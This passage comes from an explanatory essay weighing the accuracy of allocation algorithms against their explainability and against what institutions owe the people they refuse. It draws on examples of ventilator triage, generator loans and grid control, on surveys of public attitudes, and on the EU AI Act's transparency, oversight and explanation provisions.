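Even then, the loss that matters is in final decisions. In the earlier break-even example, operators with an H of 0.92 and a CR of 0.60 made 90.4% of decisions correctly with a tool that was right 95% of the time. If a readable tool raised H to 0.97 and left CR unchanged, it would need to be right only about 82% of the time to match that result. But if the company could let the opaque tool act alone, the readable one, still reviewed by operators, would have to be right 94.6% of the time to match it. A readable tool can therefore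 be much less accurate than an opaque one and still match it where people must review every decision. However, the results of Bell and colleagues suggest that a readable tool may not raise either H or CR.

Uncertainty may also affect the choice. In *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, Hammann and Wouters (2025) studied cost estimates for new products and propose that people want to interact more with a model when a task is more uncertain, which makes explainability more important relative to accuracy. Their proposal concerns people's preferences rather than the quality of their decisions, but in a storm or an outbreak of a new disease, an operator may know something that is missing from the training data.

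A company can sometimes avoid the choice by letting an opaque optimiser search thousands of switching plans and using a readable rule to reject any that would load a line above 98% in the simulator. Ventilator triage has no such check, because nobody can find out in advance whether a patient would survive. A hospital may therefore have to choose between a policy that saves a few more lives in a simulation and one that its staff can read, apply under pressure and defend.

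## What is owed to the people an allocation affects

A hospital that adopts a triage policy has to defend it to its staff, to the patients who don't get a ventilator, and to their families. Those patients and families may be entitled to reasons even if giving them never improves a decision. If operators make equally good decisions without explanations, the operational argument for explanations fails, but the accountability argument doesn't, because it concerns what an institution owes to the people it turns away.

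Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues (2023) argue in *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* that governments need a good explanation for putting one person ahead of another. The European consumer organisation BEUC adds, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), that people who don't know why they lost out can't challenge a mistake, and the organisations that use the software then escape scrutiny. Investigators have a similar need after a failure, when they have to find out what the software recommended, what data it had and what the operator did about it.

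If a hospital drew lots for its last ventilator, there would be no reason why a particular patient lost, and few people would think the hospital owed the family one. It would owe them a justification for using a lottery and evidence that it ran the lottery properly. When an institution instead decides using facts about a person, its evidence that it decided properly has to include those facts, because they may be wrong.

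### Rules, logs and appeals

Suppose that after a storm a city has ten generators to lend to people who use medical equipment at home. Its software gives each applicant a score:

score = 6 × medical need + 4 × urgency.

Both inputs run from 0 to 10, and urgency is 10 minus the number of hours that the applicant's backup battery lasts. An applicant needs a score of at least 65 to get a generator. One applicant has a medical need of 7 and, according to the city's records, a battery that lasts eight hours. The score is 42 + 8 = 50, so the city refuses the application. The battery is old and actually lasts two hours, so the score should have been 42 + 32 = 74.

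If the city publishes only the rule, the applicant learns that battery life counts, but not that the city has the wrong figure. If the city also sends the applicant's recorded data and the cut-off, the applicant needs no further explanation to redo the calculation and find the error, because the rule is short. A city that used a neural network could instead send a counterfactual, such as "You would have received a generator if your battery lasted four hours or less." If true, this would be just as useful for contesting this refusal.

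A published rule also lets people object before anyone has lost out. They might point out that the formula ignores whether an applicant lives alone. Explanations of individual refusals would reveal that omission only after people had been refused, and only to those who thought to look for it.

In one case, publishing the rule would probably have been enough. An institution put administrators ahead of frontline healthcare workers when it allocated COVID-19 vaccines, and the officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm". As Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) recount in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, the algorithm was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. Anyone could have read it if the officials had shown it to them. A readable system doesn't make an institution accountable unless someone discloses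 how it works.

An *audit log* is more useful to investigators than to the applicant. It might record the eight-hour figure, its source, which version of the software ran and who approved the result. An investigator could rerun that version with other inputs, or discover that the city had entered eight hours for everyone who left the question blank. A stored explanation is a poor substitute for these records because it may not match what determined the output. But nobody can learn from the log that this battery is old, and the applicant will probably never see the log.

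An *appeal* can correct the mistake, but people need some idea of what to appeal against. Suppose the city wrongly refuses 50 people. If they don't know the reasons and one in ten appeals, an appeal panel can correct at most five refusals. If the city sends everyone their recorded data, and half notice an error and appeal, the panel can correct up to 25. The appeal also has to come in time, because a generator is little use once the power is back, and a patient can't appeal against the order in which ambulances leave. In such emergencies, people can contest the decision only afterwards, through an investigation or a claim for compensation, so the log matters more.

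When resources are scarce, the correct reason for refusing one person may be somebody else's needs. If the appeal succeeds, the person in tenth place loses a generator. Many systems don't score people individually. Esnaashari and colleagues reviewed 75 papers on algorithms that allocate public resources such as medical care, organs and housing, and in at least 60% of them the algorithm optimised an outcome for the whole group. Such a system might refuse a patient an early operation because two shorter operations fit into the same slot. The hospital then has no personal cut-off to disclose, but it can still explain what it was trying to maximise and which competing need took the slot, without naming the other patients.

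Researchers have given these duties little attention. Only about 20% of the papers showed concern for interpretability, 32% gave an ethical basis for their chosen aim, and three out of 75 checked for bias. In the same review, where papers reported a comparison with existing practice, the algorithms cut waiting times by 49% on average and raised survival or similar measures of success by 20%. These averages may overstate the benefits, because they leave out papers that reported no figures. But if a duty to explain kept a hospital from using a system that saved lives, the patients who died as a result would also have a complaint.

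### What the public would give up

In seven studies, Nussberger and colleagues asked 2,475 people in the United States and Britain how they weigh an AI's accuracy against its explainability. Study 2 covered five kinds of allocation: vaccines, hurricane rescue, insurance payments, jobs and standby seats on flights. Each participant saw every allocation in four versions, which combined high or low stakes with plentiful or scarce resources, and rated how important it was that the AI be explainable "even if it performs accurately".

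Studies 3B and 3C used the same allocations but had participants move a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. Negative numbers mean a preference for accuracy. In Study 3C, each participant saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity.

| | Study 2: importance of explainability (1–5) | Study 3B: forced choice | Study 3C: forced choice |
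|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 84 | 112 | 1,344 |
| Average preference | – | −0.36 | −0.32 |
| Change when stakes were high | +0.85 | −0.42 | −0.28 |
| Change when resources were scarce | +0.49 | −0.30 | −0.15 |

High stakes and scarcity made people value explainability more when it required no trade-off, but also made them more willing to give it up when it reduced accuracy. These results are compatible if high stakes make both explainability and accuracy more important, but increase the importance of accuracy more.

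The preference for accuracy was moderate. The reported statistics imply that the average answer was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the neutral point in both studies. The additional effects of stakes and scarcity in Study 3C were tiny, at 0.06 and 0.03 standard deviations by the paper's measure. In a further experiment that didn't mention that stakes and scarcity could vary, scarcity no longer made a significant difference (p = 0.136). The evidence that people prefer accuracy is therefore much better than the evidence that scarcity strengthens that preference.

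The slider also posed an unrealistic choice. An AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well it explains itself, and a hospital is more likely to be choosing between systems that are right 95% and 92% of the time. Nussberger and colleagues add that they defined accuracy in terms of mistakes, which may have made it sound more important. When they instead asked 261 people to rate explainability separately for systems that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, the average rating was at least 3.72 out of 5 at every level, so people still valued explanations from the more accurate systems.

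Unlike the slider studies, two UK citizens' juries reported in 2021 distinguished healthcare from other settings. Each jury had 18 members, who spent five days comparing three AI systems with different levels of accuracy and explainability. The jurors favoured accuracy in two healthcare scenarios, but in two scenarios outside healthcare they valued explainability at least as much. They wanted explanations partly because people could learn from them and improve their prospects. That makes sense for a rejected job applicant, who can take a course and apply again, but makes less sense for a patient who urgently needs treatment. Jurors also thought explanations would help people find and correct bias, which matters in healthcare too.

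A Danish survey from the same year seems to contradict the juries. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues asked 1,027 adults to choose repeatedly between hypothetical medical AI systems that differed in six respects, then calculated how much each respect affected the choices. Explanation accounted for 27.3% and performance for 6.6%.

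Moving from no explanation to one as good as a physician's raised a system's appeal by 1.94 points on the survey's scale, while moving from a physician's level of performance to a significantly better one raised it by 0.59. The options in the survey probably account for this difference. Even the worst system performed as well as a physician, so nobody had to accept worse care than usual to get an explanation. People may insist on accuracy until a system matches a competent professional and care more about explanations after that. Researchers could test this by offering systems on both sides of that threshold in one survey.

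By far the largest factor for the Danes, ahead of both accuracy and explanation, was whether a physician remained responsible for the decision, which accounted for 46.8%. Whether anyone had tested the system for discrimination accounted for another 14.8%. Many people may want an account of the software's reasoning less than they want someone to answer for the decision, which the officials who blamed their vaccine algorithm avoided doing.

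Opinion surveys can't settle what institutions owe people. The participants in the slider studies didn't know whether they would get the vaccine or the job, so it was reasonable for them to want whichever system makes the fewest mistakes. Someone the system has just refused is in a different position and still has a claim to an explanation, even if a majority prefers accuracy.

### What European law requires

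The main duties in the European Union's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system, from deployers, which use it. Under *Article 13*, as published by the European Commission, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must state how accurate the system is, by what measure, and what circumstances could change that. They must also describe, but only "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps to explain its output and, where relevant, how deployers can collect and interpret its logs.

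The next provision concerns the people who supervise the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable them, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Making supervisors aware of this bias is easier than making them judge recommendations well. A grid company could put a warning on every screen, and its operators could still accept every wrong recommendation. But the article also requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and one way to show this would be to measure the correct rejection rate.

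Neither article gives any rights to the person who is refused a generator, but the European Commission's *Article 86* lets that person demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

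This is a right to an explanation of the decision, and an institution could probably satisfy it without explaining the inner workings of a neural network. In the generator case, the institution might have to say that software ranked the applicants, that an official approved the ranking, and that medical need and battery life decided the outcome. It is less clear whether it would also have to disclose the eight-hour figure, although the applicant can't contest the refusal without it.

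The right also excludes point 2 of the Act's list of high-risk uses. Austria's regulator RTR confirms that this point covers critical infrastructure, meaning safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Emergency services come under a different point. The wording in Statewatch's *Annex I* includes systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch ambulances, police or firefighters, or prioritise emergency patients. Examples that the European Commission has published alongside draft guidelines, together with those in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, suggest the following division:

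| Use of the software | High-risk? | Can Article 86 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Listening to emergency calls for signs of a life-threatening condition | Yes | Yes |
| Recommending where to send crews during a wildfire | Yes | Yes |
| Transcribing emergency calls | No | No |
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or load distribution | Yes | No |
| Forecasting electricity demand | No | No |
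| Warning a grid control room of a likely outage | No | No |

The first row describes a tool much like the cardiac-arrest model in Copenhagen. Even with such a tool, a patient might have no right to an explanation under this article if the software raised a correct alert and the dispatcher ignored it, because the dispatcher arguably didn't decide "on the basis of" the software's output.

It is hard to tell which grid software counts as high-risk. The Commission's examples treat anomaly detection as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions, but not when it only gives a human operator something to check. A control room could describe the same tool either way. A program that recommends switching plans for an overloaded line might also be high-risk or not, depending on whether it is intended to prevent danger or to run the grid efficiently. If it is not high-risk, Articles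 13 and 14 do not require its developer to make it transparent to operators.

The duties in Articles 13 and 14 start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in this list. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by 16 months because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The postponement doesn't mention the chapter containing Article 86, so on paper the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were also postponed, and the amended Act exempts systems already in service before the new date unless their design later changes significantly. Few people are therefore likely to benefit from the right before December 2027. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, so a public ambulance service could use an unchanged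 tool from 2026 for almost four years before the Act required anything of it.

Some people already have a stronger right to an explanation under EU data-protection law, and AlgoSoc points out that Article 86 matters only where that law doesn't provide one. Data-protection law mainly covers decisions that software makes alone, so Article 86 is most useful where a human decides with the software's advice, as in most control rooms and hospitals.

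### Aviation

Fennedy and colleagues quote the air traffic regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an AI application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. "Reliable" presumably rules out a fluent explanation that doesn't match what the software did.

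The agency has explanations for users, designers and auditors but none for passengers, and Regulation 2026/1744 doesn't add one. It requires the Commission to consider the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems when it writes rules for AI safety components in civil aviation. Those requirements include Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 86. So a passenger whose flight leaves an hour late because software gave the slot to another airline gets no explanation from this source, while an accident investigator may get a detailed one.

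### A minimum, whatever the accuracy

The accountability argument supports a duty that holds however accurate the system is. A city that picks the right people 99% of the time still owes the applicant with the old battery a way to find the error. This doesn't show that interpretability is as vital as accuracy, which would require weighing one against the other. The applicant mostly needs a statement of the city's aims, the recorded data, the cut-off and the name of someone who can correct a mistake. A city can provide all of these even if its system is opaque, so it seldom has to give up accuracy to provide them.

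The two conflict only when people need reasons to contest a decision and an opaque system can't give those reasons truthfully. In that situation, the British jurors would have favoured the more accurate system for healthcare. The case for accepting some loss of accuracy is stronger for jobs or benefits, where a refusal may rest on prejudice and people can act on what they learn.

A power company owes an explanation mostly to the public as a whole. If it has to disconnect 20,000 homes for two hours, publishing the order of disconnection in advance and a report afterwards would be more useful than sending every household the same explanation. The exception is a household with a ventilator, which needs to know before the next storm whether it is on the company's list of people to protect.
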